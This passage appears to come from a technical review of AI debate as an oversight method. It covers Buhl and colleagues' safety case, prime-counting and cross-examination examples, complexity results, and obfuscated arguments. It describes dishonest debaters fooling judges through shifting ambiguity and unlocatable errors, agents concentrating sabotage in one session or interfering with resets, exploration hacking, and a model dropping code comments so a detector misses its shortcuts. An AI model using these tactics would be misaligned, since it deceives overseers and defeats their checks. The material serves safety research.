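To keep the error rate from rising, the developers continue training while the agent is in use. Debates evaluate every action, and the developers update the model after every k steps. If one decision can cause a loss of at most ρ, a setting is low-stakes when ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Over T decisions, the total loss is then at most proportional to ρk√T + ρεT, where ε is the error rate left after training. The first term comes from the delay before each correction, and its average per decision shrinks as T grows. The second term comes from the remaining errors,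 and its average per decision stays constant.

Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to even out during training. They worry about systematic errors, such as accepting a false claim that appeals to a common human bias, because training rewards the same error repeatedly. The coding experiments in *hacktrace* include a detector with this kind of weakness. When the penalty relied on a detector based on word frequencies, the model learned to leave most comments out of its code. The detector then missed 339 of 344 shortcuts, and cheating returned to 46% of the passing solutions. More draws would not have helped, because the detector would have made the same mistake each time.

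To support the last claim, Buhl and colleagues estimate how many bad actions the agent would need for effective sabotage and compare this with the number its error rate allows. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions in a session, errs on 1 in 1,000 actions on average, and needs ten bad actions to do serious harm. It makes two errors per session on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000. But an agent that makes no errors in 999 sessions and takes only bad actions in the thousandth has the same average error rate. Training that continues during the session can interrupt such a run only if the debates detect the bad actions and the next update comes soon enough. Resetting the data centre limits coordination between sessions, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the reset.

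Buhl and colleagues consider the whole argument weak with current techniques. It lacks, among other things, a way to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. The argument also fails where a single action can cause great harm, because an update made afterwards comes too late. They suggest checking candidate actions in these cases before the agent carries them out, which requires the checker to recognise a dangerous action when it appears.

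## A branch chosen by an opponent

If a tree has only one wrong leaf, a checker who picks branches at random may not find it before the training run ends. An opponent who knows where the error is can choose the branch that leads to it. In debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue in front of a judge and each is rewarded for winning, so a model that notices a false step in the other's argument has good reason to lead the judge to it.

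Both models see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the model that said the most useful true thing as the winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither model gains by covering for the other. After training, developers can use the opening answers without running the debate.

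In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on vacation, and one model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply picks the one consideration that matters most at that point and leaves out the beaches, the weather and the other destinations. A model that suddenly proposes Hawaii loses, because it has stopped defending Alaska. The exchange ends when one side predicts that another statement would not change the judge's mind. The judge may have been confident in the wrong answer much earlier.

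The method depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

### Counting primes by halving

The clearest example of an opponent choosing a branch is a problem from the same paper, counting the prime numbers below some large limit. A computer can test any single number quickly, but a limit of 200 binary digits leaves 2^200 numbers to test. The best method known in 2018 needed roughly 2^100 steps, a 31-digit number.

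The judge can still check an answer. The answerer states the count for the whole range and for each half of it. If the total is wrong and the counts for the two halves add up to it, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and the opponent names that half. The answerer then splits that half in the same way, and the two continue until the range contains one number, which the judge tests.

There are 18 primes from 0 to 63. Suppose the answerer says 19. The table shows the debate, with the true counts in brackets. The judge never sees the true counts.

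| Range in dispute | Answerer's count | Count for lower half | Count for upper half | Half the opponent names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 (18) | 11 (11) | 8 (7) | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 (7) | 4 (4) | 4 (3) | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 (3) | 2 (1) | 2 (2) | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 (1) | 1 (0) | 1 (1) | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 49 |

The answerer now has to defend the claim that 49 is prime. The judge finds that 49 is 7 × 7, so the answerer loses. The judge has done six additions and one test.

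The answerer could have put the extra prime at another number, such as 51 or 57. It could also have claimed 14 primes in the lower half and 5 in the upper, but then both counts would have been false and the opponent could have attacked either. If it had said 18 and given true counts throughout, the opponent would have had no winning move, because every path would have ended at a number the answerer was right about.

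This tree has width 2 and depth 6, so a randomly drawn branch would end at 49 one time in 64, while the opponent reaches 49 every time. With a limit of 200 binary digits, the debate takes 200 rounds and the judge still tests only one number.

Halving can check a long sequence of steps. For a simulation of a million steps, the answerer gives the state at the start, middle and end, and the opponent says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the simulation is deterministic. If each step involves chance, a dishonest answerer can choose a slightly lucky outcome every time and reach a final state that would almost never occur, although no single step looks wrong.

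### Why one line is evidence about the whole tree

Suppose the answerer gives the correct count of 18, and the debate ends with the judge testing 61 and finding that it is prime. From this test alone, the judge learns nothing about the other 63 numbers. But the opponent wanted to win and could have steered the debate to any of them. If any split had contained a false count, the opponent would have opened it, so the debate ending at a true leaf is evidence that no split contained one.

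Irving and colleagues compare this with Go. The best first move depends on every possible continuation, and nobody can examine them all. In a game between strong players, each side looks for the reply that punishes the other's last move, so one game is a much stronger test of a move than its length suggests. An amateur can count the final score without understanding any of the moves. A game between two beginners would be far weaker evidence, because they would miss most of the punishing replies.

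Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes the comparison more exact. It replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If a model is allowed to give it a solution to check, it can settle the problems in NP, such as whether a large Sudoku puzzle can be completed. If a second model is then allowed to attack that solution, the judge can settle a wider class, and each further round of reply can widen it again.

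Irving and colleagues proved that when the number of statements in a debate may grow polynomially with the length of the question, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play produces the right answer. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Prime counting can be put in this form, because a computer can test the numbers one after another and remember only the running total. Perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns is another example.

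The proof is short because it relies mostly on a textbook result that any PSPACE problem can take the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that …", ending in a simple test. The answerer makes the "there is" moves, the opponent makes the "for every" replies, and the judge runs the test. The combining rule determines in the same way who should choose the branch. If a yes requires every sub-answer to be true, the opponent chooses, because one false sub-answer is enough to refute the claim. If one true sub-answer is enough for a yes, the answerer chooses the one it can defend.

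The correspondence between debates and PSPACE is much older than AI safety. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* traces it to work by Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976. It also describes a later theorem by Shamir, which shows that the judge can still settle every problem in PSPACE when the second player only sends random messages.

A clever opponent is still useful because Shamir's theorem covers only tasks with an exact mathematical definition, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 paper. The theorem doesn't hold when the computation has to consult a black box, such as human judgment. They show that making two models compete restores efficient checking in that case.

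### What the opponent has to know

In the prime example, the opponent named the false half six times in a row. The judge only had to add, and a dishonest answerer only had to invent numbers with the right sum, so the opponent did almost all of the difficult work. It had to know the true counts, or at least which of the two stated counts was wrong. The result depends on that knowledge. An opponent that is sure the total is wrong but doesn't know which half to blame has to guess, which is the same as choosing a half at random.

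The premise is hard to meet even for an opponent that is usually right. Suppose the tree has one wrong leaf and the opponent recognises the false half at each split with some fixed probability. One wrong choice leads into a part of the tree where everything is true, so the opponent's chance of reaching the wrong leaf is the product of the probabilities at each split.

| Chance of naming the false half at each split | Error exposed after 6 splits | Error exposed after 20 splits |
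|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 82% |
| 90% | 53% | 12% |
| 70% | 12% | 1 in 1,250 |
| 50% (guessing) | 1 in 64 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

In a binary tree of a million leaves, an opponent that chooses the correct branch nine times out of ten at each split exposes the error about as often as a random draw from a tree of eight leaves. In the debate over 200-digit binary numbers, even 99% accuracy per split would expose a false total only 13% of the time.

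An honest answerer also has to know the counts along the path, because it can lose the debate by miscounting one half even when its total is right.

In the theorem, both players are perfect, so the premise holds automatically. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the original framework as assuming an honest player who can simulate an exponential number of steps. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* distinguishes trusting an answer from verifying it. The judge in the theorem can trust the answer because it knows that the players are optimal. Debate covers a smaller class of problems when the judge must also be able to verify the answer.

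A commenter on that post argued that if some problems in PSPACE are too hard for any physical machine, nobody can build the optimal players, so an argument about how they behave doesn't establish that any real model is safe. Another commenter replied that it still helps to know what would happen at the optimum, just as people trust a learning algorithm more when there is a proof that it would eventually find the best policy. That is a reason to prefer debate to a method that would fail even with perfect players, but an overseer still needs experiments to get the number in the first column of the table. A dishonest answerer can also lower that number on purpose, by building an argument whose false step neither side can locate.

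### Answers that change with the branch

An opponent who knows where the error is can still lose if the error moves. *Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran into this at OpenAI in 2019, when they tested debate with people in both roles. The debaters argued about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

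Free-form debates did not reach this target, even with intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the dishonest one asked what "varying" meant and added another question. The team therefore made the debaters pick one claim at a time and spend the next round on it. The dishonest debaters then began using ambiguous wording.

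For example, there are four prime numbers up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose the answerer says there are five, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the second count, the answerer explains that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the opponent objects that the split counts 5 twice, the answerer explains that "between" leaves 5 out. Each defence works on its own branch because the answerer decides what "between" means only after seeing which branch the opponent has opened.

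One question would clear this up, but the physics debates had many ambiguous terms and very little room to define them. In one debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floated in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, or the ice together with the air, whose displacement does not. The dishonest debater could mean the ice alone when challenged on the increase, and the ice together with the air when challenged on the spilling. The honest debater often failed to explain this to a judge within a few hundred characters.

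The remedy, which Barnes and colleagues call cross-examination, fixes the meaning before the branch opens. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the overseer saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has seen nothing that happened after the statement and doesn't know which branch is open. The opponent can ask several times and quote any of the replies to the judge.

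In the prime debate, the opponent asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using >, < and =. If the copy says it means greater than 5 and at most 10, the opponent opens the second count, which is false because only 7 qualifies. If the copy includes 5, the opponent attacks the split instead. If different copies give different replies, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

The iceberg argument fails in the same way. If the copy says it meant the ice alone, the opponent points out that the total displacement need not rise, so nothing has to spill. If the copy says it meant the ice and the air, the opponent points out that the air escapes instead of sinking. A copy that refuses to choose is harder to deal with. Barnes and colleagues hope the opponent can rephrase the question and quote the evasions, but they admit that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat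 the rule.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination extends the range of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. These solutions may be exponentially long, too long for any player to write down or any judge to read.

Suppose a map has 2^100 regions, and a short rule determines which regions touch. The answerer falsely claims that three colours are enough to give all neighbouring regions different colours. In an ordinary debate, the opponent names two neighbours and asks for their colours. The answerer sees both questions, so it can name two different colours without ever having a colouring of the whole map.

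With saved copies of the answerer, the opponent asks one copy about the first region and another about its neighbour, and neither copy is given the other's question. If all the copies use one fixed colouring, it must give some pair of neighbours the same colour, and the opponent asks about that pair. If they don't, the opponent asks several copies about the same region until two give different colours. Saved copies therefore commit the answerer to its colouring as firmly as writing it all out in advance would.

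Barnes and colleagues make the argument with a long computation whose intermediate states are too large to show to the judge. An answerer can describe such a state so loosely that the description fits both what came before it and what comes after it, although no single state fits both. The opponent then cannot tell which half to open. Saved copies of the answerer therefore have to answer questions about individual bits of each state. This fixes the states, so the halving game can continue until it reaches a single faulty step.

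The proof requires the opponent to predict what the copies will reply, which is reasonable if both debaters are instances of the same model. It also requires the opponent to find the one bad pair among 2^100 regions, since cross-examination stops the answerer from moving an error but doesn't locate it.

Debaters may also be hard to train under this rule. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with one another but the opponent, which is also a copy, can't predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams, in which everyone is a copy of the same player and teammates must make the same move without conferring privately. They suspect that the game has no stable solution, so training might keep shifting from one strategy to another.

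People can't be copied, so human experiments need a substitute. One version relies on good faith: if a debater gives an unexpected reply about an earlier statement, both sides go back to that statement, that debater settles on a meaning, and they replay the debate from there. Another version uses teams of two. When a debater challenges a reply, the other side's second member reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question. The challenger's teammate then tries to tell the two replies apart, and the challenging team wins if the guess is right. A reader pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a team that expects to lose should challenge whether or not it has noticed anything.

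Not all later protocols have an opponent choose the branch. In a 2025 protocol, the answerer chooses it, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists how to bring counterarguments and cross-examination back into that protocol as an open problem.

### The rest of the 2020 rules

In each round of the debates that Barnes and colleagues ran under these rules, one debater defended a claim and the other defended an objection to it. At the same time, each wrote an argument of at most 250 characters, made up of two to four sub-claims, and then they listed objections to each other's arguments. A debater could concede an objection, which added it to their own argument, or challenge it. The next round was about one of the challenged objections, and the winner of the last round won the debate.

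The team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue, to test the rules under bad conditions. This hurts an honest debater less than it seems to, because a debater that raises only sound objections and challenges only unsound ones should be able to win on any of them. The opponent still influences which path the debate takes, since it decides which objections to raise against the answerer's argument.

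Judges had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so any claim both sides accepted counted as true and any clear lie decided the debate. This makes judging easier, because spotting a lie takes less skill than weighing two long arguments. The assumption is wrong if both debaters lie, but honesty is still the best strategy as long as it beats every lie. Barnes and colleagues do see a problem for training, because a model that becomes slightly less dishonest may get no reward for it and so may never become completely honest.

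By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had added rules against other tricks. One was the extra question in every round about which answer the round supports. It guards against claims that are each true but mislead together. Suppose an answerer says that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and none between 8 and 10, and concludes that there are three up to 10. Both counts are correct, so an opponent that could open only a count would lose. The extra question lets it open the step from the counts to the total and point out that 7 is missing.

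Another rule deducts a small part of a debater's score for choosing the branch. In an earlier version, a randomly selected debater chose the next question, and a dishonest debater could use each of its turns to return to the same question, so that the debate never reached a leaf. Under the new rule, if neither debater accepts the deduction, the debate ends and the judge decides. If only one accepts it, that debater chooses the next question. If both accept it, chance decides which of them chooses.

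Stalling now costs something every time, while an opponent that knows where the false step is can expect to earn back what it pays. But if a dishonest answerer is also willing to pay, the opponent chooses the branch in only about half of the rounds.

A third addition deals with claims that nobody can be sure of. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who picks the figure closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score the debaters by how strongly the outcome favours one over the other, measured by the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that outcome. The dishonest debater gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so exaggerating confidence loses about 0.09 per claim on average.

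Probabilities also help an opponent that knows only part of the truth. It may be certain that claims A and B can't both be true but not know which one is false. If it gives each claim a 50% chance separately, it seems to allow a one-in-four chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano let it give 50% for A and then 0% for B on the assumption that A is true. The judge now sees exactly what the opponent believes, but the opponent still doesn't know whether to open A or B.

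### How many bits the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out in February 2026 how much of the judge's time debate can save. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be certain of the right answer when the honest side plays well. They describe the problem as a circuit, a network of AND and OR gates that turns the input into a yes or no.

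One way to debate a circuit's output is to follow a single path from the output gate back to the input, with the two sides taking turns to choose the next step. The judge reads every choice and then one bit of the input. The total is at most one bit more than the circuit's depth.

In the other method, the answerer writes out the value of every gate, and the opponent names a faulty one. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log2(s) + 3 bits, with log2(s) to locate the gate and three for its value and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads 23 bits, compared with up to 1,001 by the path method.

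Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this written-out method cross-examination, although nobody questions a saved copy. Writing out the argument and questioning saved copies both commit the answerer to all its steps before the opponent chooses one, so the answerer can't adjust a step afterwards. Saved copies can do this even for arguments far too long to write out, which is why they reach NEXP while the written-out method stays within PSPACE.

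The written-out method can also shorten the judge's work in other debates. Suppose a judge would need 16 million steps to read an ordinary debate and decide who won. The answerer can write out those steps for the judge, and the opponent can point to one that is wrong, so the judge reads 27 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, for a question of n bits, are exactly those in PSPACE, with a technical allowance for extra information that depends only on the question's length.

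The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge has to be able to read any of them. A judge that reads k bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can reach at most about 2^k different places over all possible debates. It therefore needs to read at least log2(n) bits, or about 20 for a question of a million bits.

Letting the judge choose places at random hardly helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the answer depends on the whole of an n-bit question, a randomised judge that may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log2(n) − 3 bits, or about 17 for a million-bit question. In their proof, each bit of the question has a pair of versions that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers, and the same debate transcript could have come from either version. A judge that reads fewer than log2(n) −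 3 bits can reach fewer than an eighth of the places. For at least seven-eighths of the pairs, it sees the same thing in both versions, gives the same verdict, and is wrong about one of them. Its error rate is therefore at least 7/16, which is more than a third. Most of the 23 bits are used to direct the judge to the right place. A judge that chose a place at random wouldn't need them, but it would find the decisive bit only about once in a million tries.

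Older results seem to contradict this, but they count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, not those it reads from the question. Drucker describes one such result, a theorem by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor in which a randomised judge settles any PSPACE problem by reading a fixed number of bits of the debate, however long the debate is.

In Drucker's version of the method, the judge can check a debate by reading only a few random bits of the transcript. The debaters encode their statements with so much redundancy that a false claim can't depend on a single altered bit. When the claim is false, the honest debater can make sure that the transcript differs in a fixed fraction of its bits from any transcript the judge should accept, so a few random bits are likely to reveal a difference. The debate is still only slightly longer than the circuit that describes the judge.

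This would help an overseer a lot when the question is short and the debate is very long, but it would help little in checking a 400-page contract, because the contract is part of the question. The encoding also requires an exact description of the judge's procedure, so it doesn't carry over to human judgment, for which no such description exists. The written-out method has the same problem when the answerer has to write out the judge's own reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges that the debaters can't inspect and debaters with limited computing power as open problems.

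## Errors that neither side can locate

An opponent can lead the judge to a false step only if it has some idea where that step is. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that something is wrong, but neither can tell which step is false. Every step may be clear to the judge, despite the name, which Barnes and Christiano gave the problem in 2020. The answerer can write such an argument without knowing where the error is, so cross-examining a saved copy of the answerer doesn't help.

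By then, Barnes and Christiano had a rule against each of the dishonest debaters' other tricks, but they found none against this one. They came to think it might limit how large an argument debate can check.

### A number whose factors nobody can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding either of them. For a small example, take 91. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 91 must have factors, but the calculation doesn't reveal that they are 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and works on enormous numbers. Nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a number like RSA-2048, and RSA encryption relies on that.

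In Barnes and Christiano's example, a dishonest answerer claims that RSA-2048 has no factors. It picks a number X and gives two sub-answers, that there is no factor below X and that there is none above X. Together these imply the claim, so the combining step is valid. The answerer can limit the search to numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, because a number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than that. Exactly one sub-answer is then false, and the answerer picks X so that, as far as either debater can tell, it is equally likely to be either one.

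The opponent now has to name a side. If it could reliably name the right one, it could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times. It can't, so it guesses. The answerer splits the chosen range again, and after about 1,024 splits the debate reaches a single number, which has a less than 1 in 10^300 chance of being the factor. The judge tries the division, finds that the answerer was right about that number, and declares the answerer the winner.

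The tree has the same shape as the one for counting primes, where the opponent won every time because it knew the true counts. Splitting the range into more parts at once, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) do, shortens the debate but doesn't help the opponent. The answerer only has to write down the boundaries of a few ranges, while refuting the answerer takes a computation that nobody can carry out.

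### Four leaves, one of them false

The factoring trick depends on one famous hard problem. Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that works for any false claim, as long as the answerer has a supply of statements equally likely to be true or false. Suppose these statements are about coins tossed into sealed boxes. Neither debater can look inside, and the judge opens the boxes only for the leaf where the debate ends.

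In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be the false claim, and let A be the statement that the first coin shows heads. The answerer supports F with two sub-claims, "A" and "if A, then F". If the coin shows heads, the second is false, because A is true and F is not. If it shows tails, the first is false.

The answerer then defends each sub-claim with another coin. It supports "A" with "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". It supports "if A, then F" in the same way, using coin C. The tree now has four leaves, and the coins determine which one is false:

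| Coin A | Next coin that matters | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | B is heads | if B, then A |
| Tails | B is tails | if (if B, then A), then A |
| Heads | C is heads | if C, then (if A, then F) |
| Heads | C is tails | if (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

Exactly one of the four leaves is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The clumsy wording of the leaves prevents extra errors. If the answerer had supported "A" with a plain "B" and "if B, then A", one of the leaves would have been false whenever coin B landed tails, even if A was true. In the construction above, a true claim always splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false.

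The answerer can therefore keep splitting with new coins, and exactly one leaf will still be false. Each level doubles the number of leaves and halves the chance that a given leaf is the false one. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, each about 99.9% likely to be true. After twenty there are more than a million, each about 99.9999% likely to be true.

When the debate reaches a leaf, the answerer says that it is certainly true, while an honest opponent can say only that it is very probably true. The opponent knows that its small doubts across all the leaves add up to one certain error, but the judge sees only one leaf, which nearly always supports the answerer.

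### Why the judge can't take the opponent's word

The opponent can still truthfully say that there is an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano argue that the judge often has no reason to believe this, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument.

Both debaters know that the dishonest argument's conclusion is false. The argument fails because of a few false steps, but it is too large for anyone to find them by searching at random. Neither debater knows where they are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

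They then claim that some honest arguments look just like this. Both debaters know that the conclusion is true, but it depends on so many steps that they can't all be checked and a few errors would overturn it. A dishonest opponent claims that the argument contains enough errors to overturn the conclusion, but says it can't locate them.

Abram Demski gives a small example in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. One player shows that 2 + 2 is 4 by splitting the problem into easier sums. The other says that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked which of the first player's steps is wrong, the second player says it doesn't know, because the first player's argument tree may be huge and take a long time to examine.

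The case also assumes that the honest debater can't convince the judge that the other side would have found any error in the honest argument. If it could, the other side's failure to find one would count in the honest debater's favour. In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest debater probably could convince the judge of this. It argues that a test shows the number isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The proof is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it would be far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't think the factoring example would defeat debate.

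With other arguments, the honest debater may not know whether an error would have been found, or may know it only from an intuition built up over many examples. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

If all these premises hold, the judge has no good policy. A judge who accepts every large argument until someone points to an error will accept obfuscated ones, but one who rejects large arguments whenever the opponent expresses a general doubt will reject many true answers and teach opponents to express such doubts.

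### The physics debates

Before the 2020 experiments, Irving and others had already pointed out that the best moves in a debate might be too hard to compute. In the experiments, people debating in ordinary language could often create this situation in a way that was hard to distinguish from honest play.

Several researchers, including Mark Xu and Chris Painter, took part in many of the debates, as did paid contractors. The debaters knew more physics than the judges, who were online workers. Many of the first judges were careless, so the team introduced a screening test. To pass, people had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which selected judges who could follow an argument but not solve the puzzle. Another person, who knew about as much physics as the judges, settled questions about a puzzle's wording without seeing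 the debate.

Debaters can build an obfuscated argument without formal logic, using a method from Barnes and Christiano that the bus report can illustrate. Suppose the answerer wants to defend the false claim that free buses cut car traffic. It looks for a related statement that is probably true if the claim is true, and about 50% likely if the claim is false, such as "most people who gave up driving lived near a bus stop". It argues that the statement is true and that it supports the claim. The error is in the statement if that is false, and otherwise in the step from the statement to the claim. When the opponent challenges either part, the answerer defends that part in the same way. After many rounds, the answerer is either defending something true or has collected a large number of false but substantial claims, from which the false conclusion follows easily.

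Barnes and Christiano published trees of this kind for three puzzles, about icebergs, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string. In one tree, two sub-questions answered "yes" together support the answer "It speeds up". At the early splits it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than to read every node. A reader noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball puzzle were those that someone would give if they knew only that the claim was false.

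They also published parts of two honest trees, which were no easier to judge. One had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The widest disagreement at any of its leaves was between about 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. The other had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf. At one node the honest debater would probably have lost, because its argument needed quotations from Wikipedia that might not exist.

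This is thin evidence for a general claim. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". In the interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can produce such arguments. They had written several, looked them over, and concluded that a practised debater could probably do so reliably, but Barnes did not think that others should necessarily be convinced. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and is probably where debates end up in some settings. The first claim is fair, but the 2020 trees are little evidence of how often trained models would do the same.

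### Back to a random draw

An opponent that can't tell a true sub-answer from a false one has to choose a branch at random. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, likewise says that the opponent can do no better than random guessing against an obfuscated argument. The chance of detecting the error is then the same as for a randomly drawn branch, about one in a million for the logic tree with twenty levels.

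The 2020 rule that deducts part of a debater's score for choosing the branch would make the problem slightly worse, because an opponent that is guessing loses points in every round and almost never recovers them. Training would then teach the opponent to stop challenging large arguments and teach the answerer to produce more of them.

Buhl and colleagues name obfuscated arguments as the main way the debate part of their safety case could fail. That part depends on a debate giving the same result as expanding the whole tree. With an obfuscated argument, expanding the whole tree would expose the false leaf, but the debate would miss it.

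### From PSPACE to MA

Nobody expected real models to match the perfect players in the PSPACE theorem. Barnes and Christiano now think they were too optimistic in hoping that models would learn clever ways of representing a problem and so be able to navigate trees far too large to write out.

If the opponent has limited computing power and the argument may be obfuscated, the opponent's failure to object to a branch does not show that the branch is correct. The judge can then rely only on steps that a debater has been able to check. A debater that runs in polynomial time can check only polynomially many steps, and it could have written out an argument of that length in full.

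This leaves the class MA, named after Merlin and Arthur. It contains the problems for which a powerful prover, Merlin, can write a single polynomial-length argument that convinces Arthur, a judge who has limited time, can toss coins, and may occasionally be wrong. MA is like NP with a judge who can use randomness. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA.

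One reader suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments in plain language at the start, so that each could quote the other's weak passages. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate might run in practice, but it makes the debate as long as the argument. A full binary tree with 100 levels has about 2^100 nodes, too many for any debater to write out.

The loss also affects honest answers unrelated to hard mathematics. An expert can often be 90% sure of something but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that gives an answer because a rule of thumb has worked throughout its training. In a debate, the model could state the rule's success rate on each half of the training data and invite a challenge to either figure. But training doesn't produce a record of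 these rates, so neither debater knows them or can tell which half to dispute.

### Arguing that the argument is suspicious

Another reader thought that the honest debater should instead debate whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. This should work against the factoring trick, because a judge can understand that nobody can check a statement like "no factor in this range".

Barnes and Christiano considered two signs that might reveal other obfuscated arguments. One is that the argument doesn't match the debater's actual reasons for its view. But an honest debater may also have to replace its real reasoning, which relied on shortcuts and instincts, with something the judge can follow. The other is that the argument is long and fails if any one of many steps fails, which was also true of the honest trees.

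An expert may notice that an argument looks odd, but the argument only has to look normal to the judge. The expert may be suspicious because physics problems get messy when approached in a certain way, which is difficult to prove in a debate. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, a judge might suspect an argument that uses forces where energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics even Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

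In the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving look for a way to test the suspicion. In the factoring debate, the opponent can multiply two large primes it has chosen and ask a fresh copy of the answerer about the factors of the product. The copy hasn't seen the debate and can't tell this number from the original. If it claims there is no factor in a range that contains one of the chosen primes, the opponent can expose the lie by showing that prime.

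This needs test questions that look exactly like the questions in the debate but whose answers the opponent knows in advance. For some problems, making such a question is as hard as answering one. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of proof-of-work puzzles, in which a player must search for an input that a scrambling function maps to a rare kind of output. The opponent could make a puzzle with a known solution only by solving it. The copy can also reply that it doesn't know, which counts against the answerer only if the two questions are equally hard. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they don't know how to state this condition in a useful form.

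### Keeping to arguments that one error refutes

Demski proposes not relying on very deep trees. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* assumes that every bad argument has a refutation that a person can understand, and that every bad refutation has one too. The judge assesses each statement on its merits and doesn't have to assume that at least one player is honest.

In the discussion with Barnes, Demski distinguishes statements that no single honest reply could overturn from statements that would survive a long debate. An example of the first kind is the claim that a particular tour of fifty cities is shorter than 5,000 km, where the answerer lists the distance of every leg. If one distance is false, the opponent names that leg and the judge looks it up. If the answerer instead claims that no tour of those cities is shorter than 5,000 km, there is generally no such list, and the claim may rest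 on a vast tree of cases. Demski would have judges believe the claim about the particular tour, but not a claim that rests on such a tree.

One short reply can challenge a false distance, so during training even a slight advantage for the truth can make opening statements honest early on, and then the replies to them. Exposing a lie deep in a large tree requires both debaters to follow the tree down faithfully for many rounds, which untrained debaters have no reason to do. They may instead learn to push the contradiction further down.

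Barnes objected that if judges can't rely on unexamined claims, debate will give wrong answers to almost every question that needs a large argument, and that an overseer would have to run an exponential number of debates to get a right answer. Demski replied that the proposal was meant only for problems with short explanations. Developers could then extend it in stages by freezing a trained debate system and letting the judge consult it while training the next one, so that the judge could check slightly larger claims each time. Barnes thought this sounded the same as trusting the lower parts of the tree. The frozen system wouldn't solve the factoring case either, because it can't tell which range contains the factor.

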